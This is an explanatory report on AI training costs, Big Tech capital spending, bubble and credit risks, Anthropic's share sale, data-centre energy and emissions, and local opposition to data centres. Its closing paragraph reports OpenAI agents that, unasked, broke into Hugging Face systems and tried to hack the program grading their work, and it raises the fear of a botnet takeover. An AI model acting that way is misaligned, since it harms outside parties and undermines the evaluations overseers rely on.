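Developers rarely disclose what a final training run costs, so outsiders estimate it. At Epoch AI's typical price of $44 billion per gigawatt, a site the size of Colossus 2 costs about $42 billion. If that cost is spread evenly over five years, three months of use costs about $2.1 billion, during which the site could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Excluding electricity and staff, a run of 10^26 FLOP therefore costs about $70 million, and one the size of Grok 4's costs about $350 million. A developer that rents its chips or uses older ones pays more.

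Since 2024, Epoch AI has raised its estimate of annual cost growth for the largest training runs from about 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold. Starting from $100 million, the cost of such a run would reach $1.4 billion after three years at the old rate and $4.3 billion at the new one. Both rates describe the most expensive runs, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from much smaller ones.

A laboratory spends far more on research as a whole than on a single training run. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) uses the company's prospectus to estimate how it divides its compute spending. In the first half of 2026, at least $5.9 billion of an $8.9 billion bill went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, while serving customers took $2.4 billion. A $70 million training run would be about 1% of that $5.9 billion.

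| Cost | Recent figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | About $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, or $700 million for 10^27 | A few months |
| One laboratory's research compute | At least $5.9 billion at Anthropic | First half of 2026 |
| Data centres and other capital spending | $720 billion to $740 billion at four companies | 2026 |

These costs overlap because data centre owners recover their money through the rent that laboratories pay for compute. Adding the rows together would therefore count some spending twice.

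### Plans for 2026 and beyond

The $740 billion is the top of the range that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have given investors for capital spending, or money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows how their plans grew during the year.

| Company | Plan in January (billions) | Plan in October (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 | $220 |
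| Alphabet | $175 to $185 | $195 to $205 |
| Microsoft | At least $140 (estimate) | $170 |
| Meta | $115 to $135 | $135 to $145 |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft trimmed its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

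Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future payments under contracts that these four companies and Oracle have already signed, according to IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that have not started and run for up to 30 years.

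Some of the $3 trillion will become capital spending in later years, so it is not a yearly budget. It also covers things that have little to do with AI data centres, including Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.

### What the spending has to earn

Accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life and call the yearly charge depreciation. If all $740 billion bought equipment that lasts five years, depreciation would be $148 billion a year (740 ÷ 5), not counting power and staff.

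Buildings last longer, which lowers the figure. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose all four companies divide their money that way, and that equipment lasts five years and buildings 20:

**(0.65 × 740) ÷ 5 + (0.35 × 740) ÷ 20 ≈ 96 + 13 = $109 billion a year**

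That is about a quarter less than $148 billion. How long the chips last matters more than how long the buildings do.

| Assumption about the $740 billion | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| All equipment, lasting five years | $148 billion |
| 65% equipment lasting six years, 35% buildings lasting 20 | $93 billion |
| 65% equipment lasting five years, 35% buildings lasting 20 | $109 billion |
| 65% equipment lasting three years, 35% buildings lasting 20 | $173 billion |

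Revenue has reached this range. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI services in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $33 billion in all of 2025, Adam Levine of Barron's reports in Mint. The 2026 pace is about $236 billion a year, more than any figure in the table. Revenue in 2025 was far below the equivalent cost. The four companies spent over $400 billion that year, which comes to more than $80 billion a year if what they bought lasts five years.

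But each year's charge adds to the earlier ones. If the companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, the annual charge for three years of spending will be about $430 billion assuming everything lasts five years, or about $315 billion with the mix of equipment and buildings. Revenue would have to rise well above its 2026 pace to match that, and it also has to cover electricity, interest, salaries and marketing.

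The comparison is too harsh in other ways, because Menlo's figure leaves out consumers and the capital spending also supports web search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. Still, these four companies are not the whole industry, so the total for AI could be higher or lower than the example suggests.

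### The bubble argument

People who call the boom a bubble make four main claims: revenue is too far behind spending, companies are borrowing too much, suppliers are funding their own customers, and chips lose their value too quickly.

The research firm Gartner expects data-centre operators to need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while AI brings in only $3.6 trillion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. If the period starts in 2026 and Menlo's $236 billion is a fair starting point, revenue would have to grow about 2.1-fold every year to total $8.5 trillion, whereas Gartner's forecast implies growth of about 1.6-fold. Growth in 2026 has been far above either rate, but sustaining 2.1-fold growth would mean revenue of about $4.6 trillion in 2030 alone, nearly 8% of what all the world's workers earn.

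Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares today's AI spending with the early years of the company's cloud business, when Amazon invested for years before demand caught up. The precedent is real, but The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* points out that building the cloud business cost a fraction as much.

Customers also have to find the services worth paying for. Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, said in October that most companies cannot find a return on their investment and that "people are just wasting money". Broadcom profits from the AI boom, so his remark is harder to dismiss than a critic's would be.

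The claim about debt has become stronger since October 2025, when the usual reply was that rich companies were paying for the boom themselves. The Week's *Supersized* quotes Liz Hoffman of Semafor expressing that view. In 2025 the four largest spenders had $163 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capital spending), according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex*. Over the 12 months to September 2026 they had $62 billion, and in the last quarter of that period Amazon, Alphabet and Meta paid out more than they took in.

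Much of what the big technology companies owe does not yet count as debt, because a company normally records a lease as a liability only once the building is available. In August, CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* reported that five companies owed $1.09 trillion on leases that had not begun, nearly four times the lease liabilities on their books. Oracle looks the most exposed. It had promised $260 billion, mostly on leases of 15 to 19 years, and warned that its customers' contracts might end before the leases do.

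Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could restore their cash flow by building less, since their older businesses brought in more than half a trillion dollars of operating cash in 2025. That income protects them well against bankruptcy, but if they built less, AI developers would get fewer new chips.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to measure how much suppliers fund their customers. According to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report, investors in 14 deals since 2023, mostly the largest cloud companies, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue from services and chip orders.

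Amazon and Anthropic have one such arrangement. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, may invest another $20 billion, and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Mint's *Explained* notes that if Anthropic uses less, it must pay the difference. Critics worry that this circular flow of money makes demand look larger than it is.

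However, the funding is not purely circular. Even if Amazon provided all $48 billion, Anthropic would have to find the other $62 billion from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue also comes from many outside businesses, including 11,900 that each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Nearly half of that revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these companies are mostly selling Anthropic's products to other buyers.

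The more serious danger is that one AI developer's failure could spread to its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the big cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If either developer could not pay, its suppliers would lose their investment and their best customer.

Nobody knows how long current chips will stay profitable to run. Critics expect newer models to make them obsolete before they recover their cost. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Chris Bryant of Bloomberg (2026) describes one way this could happen. Where power is short, a company may remove working chips to make room for more efficient ones. So far, however, demand for rented AI servers exceeds supply and prices are rising, which keeps older chips in use. If supply caught up, their value could fall quickly.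 A three-year life would raise the yearly cost in the example from $109 billion to $173 billion.

### What the IMF and the Bank of England fear

In October 2025, the IMF's then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said losses from a fall in AI shares need not spread through the financial system because companies had funded the boom mainly with equity. By October 2026, the IMF had changed its view and named an AI-driven market correction as one of three main near-term risks to financial stability, along with cyberattacks and a jump in government bond yields.

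The largest cloud companies now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Investors have borrowed more too. In July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI bets made with borrowed money, and had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral. The Bank of England raised similar concerns that month about borrowing in the stock market and about bonds issued by AI companies.

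The IMF also worries about the wider economy. AI investment has helped offset the effects of war in the Middle East and high energy prices, so weaker investment would remove "a key engine of growth" (quoted in The Irish Times, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, 2026).

Warnings of this kind are a poor guide to timing. In October 2025, the Bank of England called share valuations "comparable to the peak" of the dotcom bubble, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Financial institutions sound a warning over AI bubble*. The boom then grew much larger. By late 2026, however, lenders had started to act on their doubts.

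### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

The trouble began with the neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI chips and pay for them mostly with debt. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owes about $50 billion. In mid-October the yield on some of its bonds rose to between 15% and 16%, and the cost of insuring $10 million of its debt reached about $1.2 million a year, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. At one point that cost implied a 60% chance of default. Probabilities implied this way somewhat overstate the likely rate of default, because insurers charge extra for taking the risk.

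By November, convertible debt that CoreWeave had issued in September was trading at 67 cents on the dollar. Part of the drop reflects the company's share price, which had nearly halved since 6 October, because holders can exchange the debt for shares. But the yields on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds leave little doubt that lenders were worried.

A company can have full data centres and still struggle if it borrowed too much to build them. Meta has promised CoreWeave $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI has promised about $22 billion, while Nvidia has agreed to buy any unrented capacity until April 2032. In its latest quarter, CoreWeave's revenue more than doubled to nearly $2.6 billion, but its net loss also more than doubled, to $626 million, largely because of interest on its debt.

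Other neoclouds met the same reluctance. Arkady Volozh, who runs Nebius, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed", and the Australian company Firmus withdrew its share sale. Lenders still backed projects close to completion but asked for more compensation on those further off. Expensive loans hurt neoclouds most because they have no older business whose income can cover the interest.

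Larger companies hurried to raise money while they could. Oracle said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but in November it sold $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of shares. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow after $45 billion of capital spending in the quarter, but the day after reporting its results it sold $25 billion of debt, its first such sale since 2017. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares, and SpaceX arranged a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

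Levine reads this as a rush by companies that fear they may not be able to get financing later. That seems right, but the companies did raise the money. Investors had become choosier about whom they funded but had not stopped funding AI.

### Anthropic's share sale

On 18 November, during this sell-off, Anthropic completed the largest stock-market debut on record. The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, and about $79.4 billion of that went to the company, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). The shares sold for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78.

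Another $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Several of these companies are Anthropic's suppliers, so their investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence. The sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options, below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, had reported as the expected range in October.

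Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. By the end of October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion from a month earlier. Growth has been uneven, with revenue more than doubling in the second quarter and rising 47% in the third.

Anthropic's reported net loss for those nine months was $104 billion, mostly from a non-cash accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into its shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed, and it had to record the $94.3 billion increase in these and similar obligations as a loss. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $1.3 billion.

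Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then lost $567 million in the third. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.08 to $1.72, partly because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and demand had exceeded what it booked.

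Serving customers is profitable. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that runs Claude for them, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Most of what remains goes to research. Anthropic could make a large profit for a while by cutting research, but customers can switch to a rival with a better model.

The biggest risk is Anthropic's commitment to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly seven times the $132 billion of cash and short-term investments it held in September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* adds that this total excludes between $125 billion and $150 billion of planned spending on Google's chips. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its large contracts, but from early 2027 it can give 90 days' notice to leave a SpaceX deal worth up to $120.5 billion.

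Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that only about $70 billion of the total falls due within 12 months. With the money from the share sales, Anthropic has about $237 billion, more than three times that amount. Payments then rise to roughly $120 billion a year, because about $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. To cover $120 billion a year in compute commitments at the same ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $207 billion, roughly 2.5 times its October pace. It would reach that level in about a year if its annualized revenue kept growing by $10 billion a month. If revenue stalled near its present level, the commitments would eventually exceed it.

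Anthropic's finances are also a poor guide to the whole industry's. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly four times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI has put off its own share sale until at least 2027, so it still depends on private investors and suppliers.

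### What a crash would do to capabilities

A crash would first reduce the number of new data centres. If the four largest spenders halved their capital spending, they would still spend about $370 billion a year, slightly less than in 2025. Spending in 2025 was enough for rapid progress, and the same money now buys more computing. Total capacity would keep growing, but much more slowly than developers have planned.

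Final training runs would be easy to protect from cuts because they are a small part of total spending. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $700 million, or 0.1% of the four companies' $740 billion in capital spending for 2026. Spending on research compute is a better measure of what is at stake, because developers need that compute for the experiments that make the next run worthwhile. If Anthropic used the same share of its compute for research in the third quarter as in the first half, it was spending about $26 billion a year on research compute. That is under 4% of the four companies' capital spending, and Anthropic has enough cash to sustain it for years if its customers stay.

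A crash might make compute cheaper. When a neocloud fails, its chips pass to lenders or new owners, who would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, argues that an industrial bubble benefits society even if it bursts, and the usual example is the fibre-optic cables that telecom companies laid before their own crash. But chips age in a few years, so developers would have less time to benefit. Anthropic would gain less than most, because long contracts oblige it to keep paying its existing suppliers.

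Over a longer period, the loss of spending growth would matter more. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would lengthen at about a quarter of their former rate if spending stopped rising and compute grew only through cheaper chips, by about 1.4-fold a year. That is probably too pessimistic now that AI does some of the research, but it gives an idea of how much recent progress has relied on growing budgets.

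The effect of a crash on AI research would also depend on its cause. The IMF sees growing evidence that AI capabilities may need less investment than people expected, and Anthropic's small training runs also suggest this. If investors sold for that reason, data centre owners could lose a lot of money while models kept improving. A crash would be much worse for AI research if customers stopped paying because the models had disappointed them, since laboratories would lose both revenue and investors. OpenAI would probably have to cut its research before Anthropic did, because it has larger losses and has not held a public share sale.

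## Environmental costs and opposition to data centres

AI developers that have money and chips still need sites for data centres, and in 2026 many American towns refused to host them. The environmental case against AI is that its data centres add to carbon emissions, use scarce water and raise other people's electricity bills, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Even if all of this is true, these costs slow AI only when voters, governments or the companies themselves act on them.

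### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reported that the IEA projected 945 terawatt-hours for 2030.

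The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, hardly changed that forecast despite a year of very fast construction. It puts data centres' electricity consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17%, and projects 950 in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Shortages of chips and equipment have made a much steeper rise before 2030 less likely, though the agency thinks growth after that could be higher than its central projection.

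The update's growth figures imply that AI-focused data centres used at most about 43% of all data-centre electricity in 2025, assuming other data centres did not cut their consumption. Electricity use rose that year by 50% at AI-focused data centres and by about 70 terawatt-hours at all data centres combined. The AI-focused ones therefore added at most about 70 terawatt-hours, which means they used at most 140 in 2024 and 210 in 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 is fairly consistent with this limit. That much capacity would use 263 terawatt-hours a year at full power, but a lot of it opened during the year and data centres rarely run at full power.

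### From one query to a yearly total

Many arguments about AI's footprint start from the energy used by a single question to a chatbot. The yearly total is then simple:

**yearly energy = energy per query × queries per year**

Five trillion queries at 0.8 watt-hours each would use 4 terawatt-hours. The IEA calculates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours, which is under 1% of the electricity data centres use now. Short text queries therefore account for only a small part of data centres' electricity use.

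Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. If 1% of those 5 trillion queries became agent tasks that each used 1,000 times as much energy, the total would rise from 4 to about 44 terawatt-hours, and the agents would account for nine-tenths of it. A published figure for a typical query can therefore be accurate but nearly useless for estimating the total, and it usually leaves out training and experiments as well.

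Better efficiency has not reduced total electricity use. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in the year before, they did the equivalent of about 15 times as much work. The number of active users at the main providers only tripled, so most of the remaining increase came from heavier use and from training. Efficiency contributed to this growth by making agents and video cheap enough to sell widely. While chips and power are scarce, a developer that halves the energy per task will usually run twice as many tasks.

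Google's electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025 (Joshi, 2026, *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*). Google uses that electricity for much more than AI, but the increase alone is three times the IEA's upper estimate for replacing every internet search with AI.

### Why estimates of emissions and water differ

Analysts estimate a data centre's emissions by multiplying its electricity use by the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. They can use the grid's average rate or its marginal rate, which counts only the plants that run harder to meet the new demand. Suppose a grid gets half its power from gas, at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and half from wind and nuclear plants that emit almost nothing. The average rate is 200 grams. But the wind and nuclear plants already run whenever they can, so the gas plants supply the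 extra power for a new data centre, and the marginal rate is 400 grams. A data centre using one terawatt-hour a year therefore causes 200,000 tonnes of emissions at the average rate and 400,000 at the marginal rate.

The marginal rate better estimates the emissions a new data centre adds, but the estimate is too high if the developer also pays for clean power plants that nobody would otherwise have built.

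Companies usually adjust their reported emissions for the clean power they buy. A renewable energy certificate lets its buyer count a unit of renewable electricity as its own, but some certificates come from plants that would have run anyway. Microsoft paused its use of certificates of that kind in its 2025 financial year. Emissions from the power it buys then rose from nearly 2% of its total emissions to 13%, according to Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026). Based on the company's totals, they rose from about 0.3 million tonnes to 2.6 million. Microsoft's electricity use did not rise close to eightfold, so most of the increase came from the change in accounting. The new figure is more accurate, but it is hard to compare with the previous year's.

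A data centre's reported water use depends on which uses are counted. Amazon's data centres used 2.5 billion gallons, or 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, against an industry average of 0.84, according to *Amazon Data Center Emissions Top Those Of An Entire Country* (Kenney, 2026). At the average rate, they would have used 14 billion gallons. Such figures normally include only water used at the site, not the water that power stations evaporate to generate the electricity or that chip factories use. A company that replaces evaporative cooling with electric chillers can therefore report less water use while the power station supplying it uses more.

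Google consumed 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that projects the company funded put back 7.7 billion gallons, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. Microsoft says that, for the first time, it put back more water than it withdrew. Such projects do little for a town whose river or aquifer supplies a data centre if they are located elsewhere, and Microsoft accepts that a global total is not enough.

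### Company emissions and climate goals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the cloud companies' emissions accounts include much of the carbon from their models. The figures below for Google and Amazon come from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*, and those for Microsoft from Tom's Hardware (2026).

| Company | Emissions, latest year | Since the base year | Goal |
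|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up 18% | Up 82% since 2019 | Halve emissions by 2030 |
| Amazon | Up 16% | Up 58% since 2019 | Carbon neutral by 2040 |
| Microsoft | Up 25% | Up 58% since 2020 | Carbon negative by 2030 |

Google would have to cut its emissions by about 73% to reach half their 2019 level, which means 23% a year for five years. Microsoft hopes to pay for the removal of more carbon than it emits. It emitted 20.3 million tonnes in its latest year, and it expects the 29 removal projects it added in 2025 to remove 45 million tonnes over three decades, or 1.5 million a year. Meta's emissions rose by 45%, and in November the company was reconsidering its 2030 climate goal, according to *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026).

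Clean electricity would solve only part of the emissions problem. Google's emissions from electricity fell by 3% in 2025 while its electricity consumption rose by 37%. Most of the increase in its total emissions came from manufacturing chips and servers. At Amazon, which also has a huge delivery business, supply chain emissions make up three-quarters of the total and rose by 20%, according to McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*. Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34%.

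In November Amazon set a new goal to emit 65% less carbon per unit of electricity by 2030 than in 2019 (Hurst, 2026, *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*). Its total electricity emissions can still rise if its electricity use grows enough. Google's electricity use is already about 3.5 times its 2019 level. If Amazon's grew by the same factor and it met the goal exactly, its electricity emissions would still be about 23% higher than in 2019 (3.5 × 0.35 = 1.23).

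Climate goals have not visibly slowed construction. All four companies raised their spending plans during 2026.

New gas plants will make the goals harder to reach. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Running 20 gigawatts all year at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would emit about 70 million tonnes, not far below Amazon's whole footprint of 80.8 million. Actual emissions would probably be lower, because a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more capacity than developers use. Developers have also cleared land or started building for only about a fifth of the US projects the agency tracks by satellite.

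Data centres' climate damage is moderate in global terms. The IEA projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of global electricity emissions. For people who live beside a gas plant, local pollution is a more immediate concern. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national opposition partly to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from xAI's site.

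### Who pays for the grid

Electricity bills have probably turned more voters against data centres than carbon emissions have. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026), Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters calls the issue a proxy for affordability. A resident quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that when a utility improves its network for a data centre, its customers pay for the work, not the developer.

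A data centre can raise or lower what other customers pay for electricity, depending on the local grid. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours from existing plants, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it needs new plants and lines costing $400 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the figure rises to 11.7 cents. If the data centre then uses only half the power it asked for, the figure reaches 12.7 cents.

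That last case is a real risk, because developers often request larger connections than they need at first. But if a regulator makes the developer pay the $400 million, other customers gain from the new demand.

National evidence on whether data centres raise household bills is weaker than either side suggests. Reuters reports in *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) that growing demand from data centres is raising bills in large parts of the country. The IEA says data centres do not necessarily raise prices. The conflict in the Middle East also raised energy prices, so a higher bill in a town with a new data centre is not enough to show that the data centre caused the increase.

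### What the counts of blocked projects include

Residents also object to noise from cooling equipment and to the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts how often such opposition succeeds. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opposition succeeded against at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter figures at 45 projects and $68 billion.

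Both counts cover projects that opponents blocked or delayed, though headlines often mention only the blocked ones. In Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, delayed projects made up $46 billion of the total. If the split were the same for the first half of 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion total would be blocked projects. The split may have changed, and a project blocked or delayed in both quarters may be counted twice.

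Data Center Watch describes the value of projects affected by opposition in the first quarter of 2026 as roughly matching all of 2025, but its 2025 total was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), so the quarter reached about 83% of that. The value then fell by almost half in the second quarter, although the number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 to 833.

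Dollar values are a poor measure of lost computing capacity. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, the $198 billion in disputed projects would amount to 4.5 gigawatts, or about 14 gigawatts if the announced values left out the computing equipment. Goldman Sachs expects roughly 50 gigawatts of new US capacity to open in 2026 and 2027 combined. The disputed projects could therefore equal 9% to 28% of that capacity, but many of them would have opened after 2027 or never.

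*Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) compares the second-quarter figure with $745 billion of planned spending in 2026. This comparison may understate the opposition, because the planned spending is worldwide while the second-quarter figure covers only the United States.

### From local refusals to moratoria

State legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, by executive order. For a year, the state will not issue new environmental permits to data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, while officials study their effects and write standards.

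New York gave up little by banning new data centres. The state had 148 data centres but only six in planning in February, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Very large electricity users with more than 12 gigawatts of demand were waiting to connect to its grid in May, but that total included other industries and probably many projects that nobody will build.

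On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures related to data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects. Other tallies range up to 50, partly because they cover different dates. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), for example, uses a Ballotpedia count for the whole year. No state held a statewide vote on banning data centres, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) could suggest otherwise.

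Many of the measures are limits rather than bans, and some last only 180 days. But the most common cap, 25 megawatts, amounts to a ban on data centres for frontier AI. Colossus 2's computing equipment needs about 38 times that much power. In Sunbury, Ohio, 78% of voters approved such a cap, blocking a $2 billion Amazon data centre, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

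The issue also affected larger races. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Democrats who had promised restrictions won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Republican senator Josh Hawley then backed a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

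### The replies

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, as their defenders point out, but this does not answer local objections. In the United States, they cluster in a few places, and the IEA expects them to cause nearly half of the rise in the country's electricity use by 2030.

A second reply is that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that existing applications, such as better control of factories, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity that data centres may use in 2030. But the saving depends on companies using AI far more widely to cut energy use, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes how slowly that is happening. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused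 by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving.

Google says nine of its products helped others avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. This is weak evidence about how large language models affect emissions, because the products include thermostats and driving directions, and the figure depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the products.

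Direct payments address the complaints better. New York's order proposes that developers contribute to a fund for grid improvements and new clean power. Data centres could also install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries worldwide by 2030, which could help the grid if operators have a reason to share them. Some commentators cited by The Week think voters want better terms such as these rather than a country without data centres. The 25-megawatt caps suggest that many towns had not been offered terms they liked, or no longer trusted the companies to keep them.

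### Stopped or moved

Opposition can stop a particular project, but its effect on total construction depends on what the developer does next. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that some developers would rather expand existing campuses than fight over new ones. Approved projects often keep their rights under state law, and limits on new construction make those projects more valuable. Amazon, Google and the other large owners could therefore lose individual sites and still charge AI developers higher rents at their existing ones.

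Companies can build other projects abroad. Alphabet announced a $15 billion data-centre plan in Malaysia the day after the election, though it must have been preparing a plan that size for much longer. Training is easier to move overseas than services that must respond quickly to American users.

Moving data-centre projects between US states may become harder. Texas and Georgia had growing power supplies, which made them natural destinations for projects that other states refused. Metro Atlanta leads the country in data-centre construction, but Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has promised a statewide pause by executive order. The order may not survive in court.

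According to a consultant quoted by Sunnucks, 26% of the 633 gigawatts of planned US capacity is in states whose new governors plan an immediate halt. Most of that capacity was unlikely to open soon, since Goldman expects all US data centres to use only 66 gigawatts in 2027. A more useful figure is Goldman's estimate that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned US data centres.

Opposition has so far mostly delayed and moved projects, and there is no evidence from 2026 that it slowed model development. Its effect on computing capacity will come later, because a large data centre takes about two years to build after it gets permits. Amazon did not plan to start work at Sunbury until 2028. Restrictions that begin in 2027 would mainly reduce the capacity that opens from 2029 onward, when developers may already be short of power and money.

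## The case for slowing AI on purpose and what it has changed

Most towns that refuse a data centre are protecting their own bills, water and land, but other people want AI itself to advance more slowly. In 2026 the heads of the two leading laboratories came to partly share this view.

### Four arguments for restraint

The argument from catastrophe is that models will soon be able to do enormous damage, safety methods are improving too slowly to prevent it, and developers would use extra time to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive defends all three claims in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His main example is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anything, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small,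 but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

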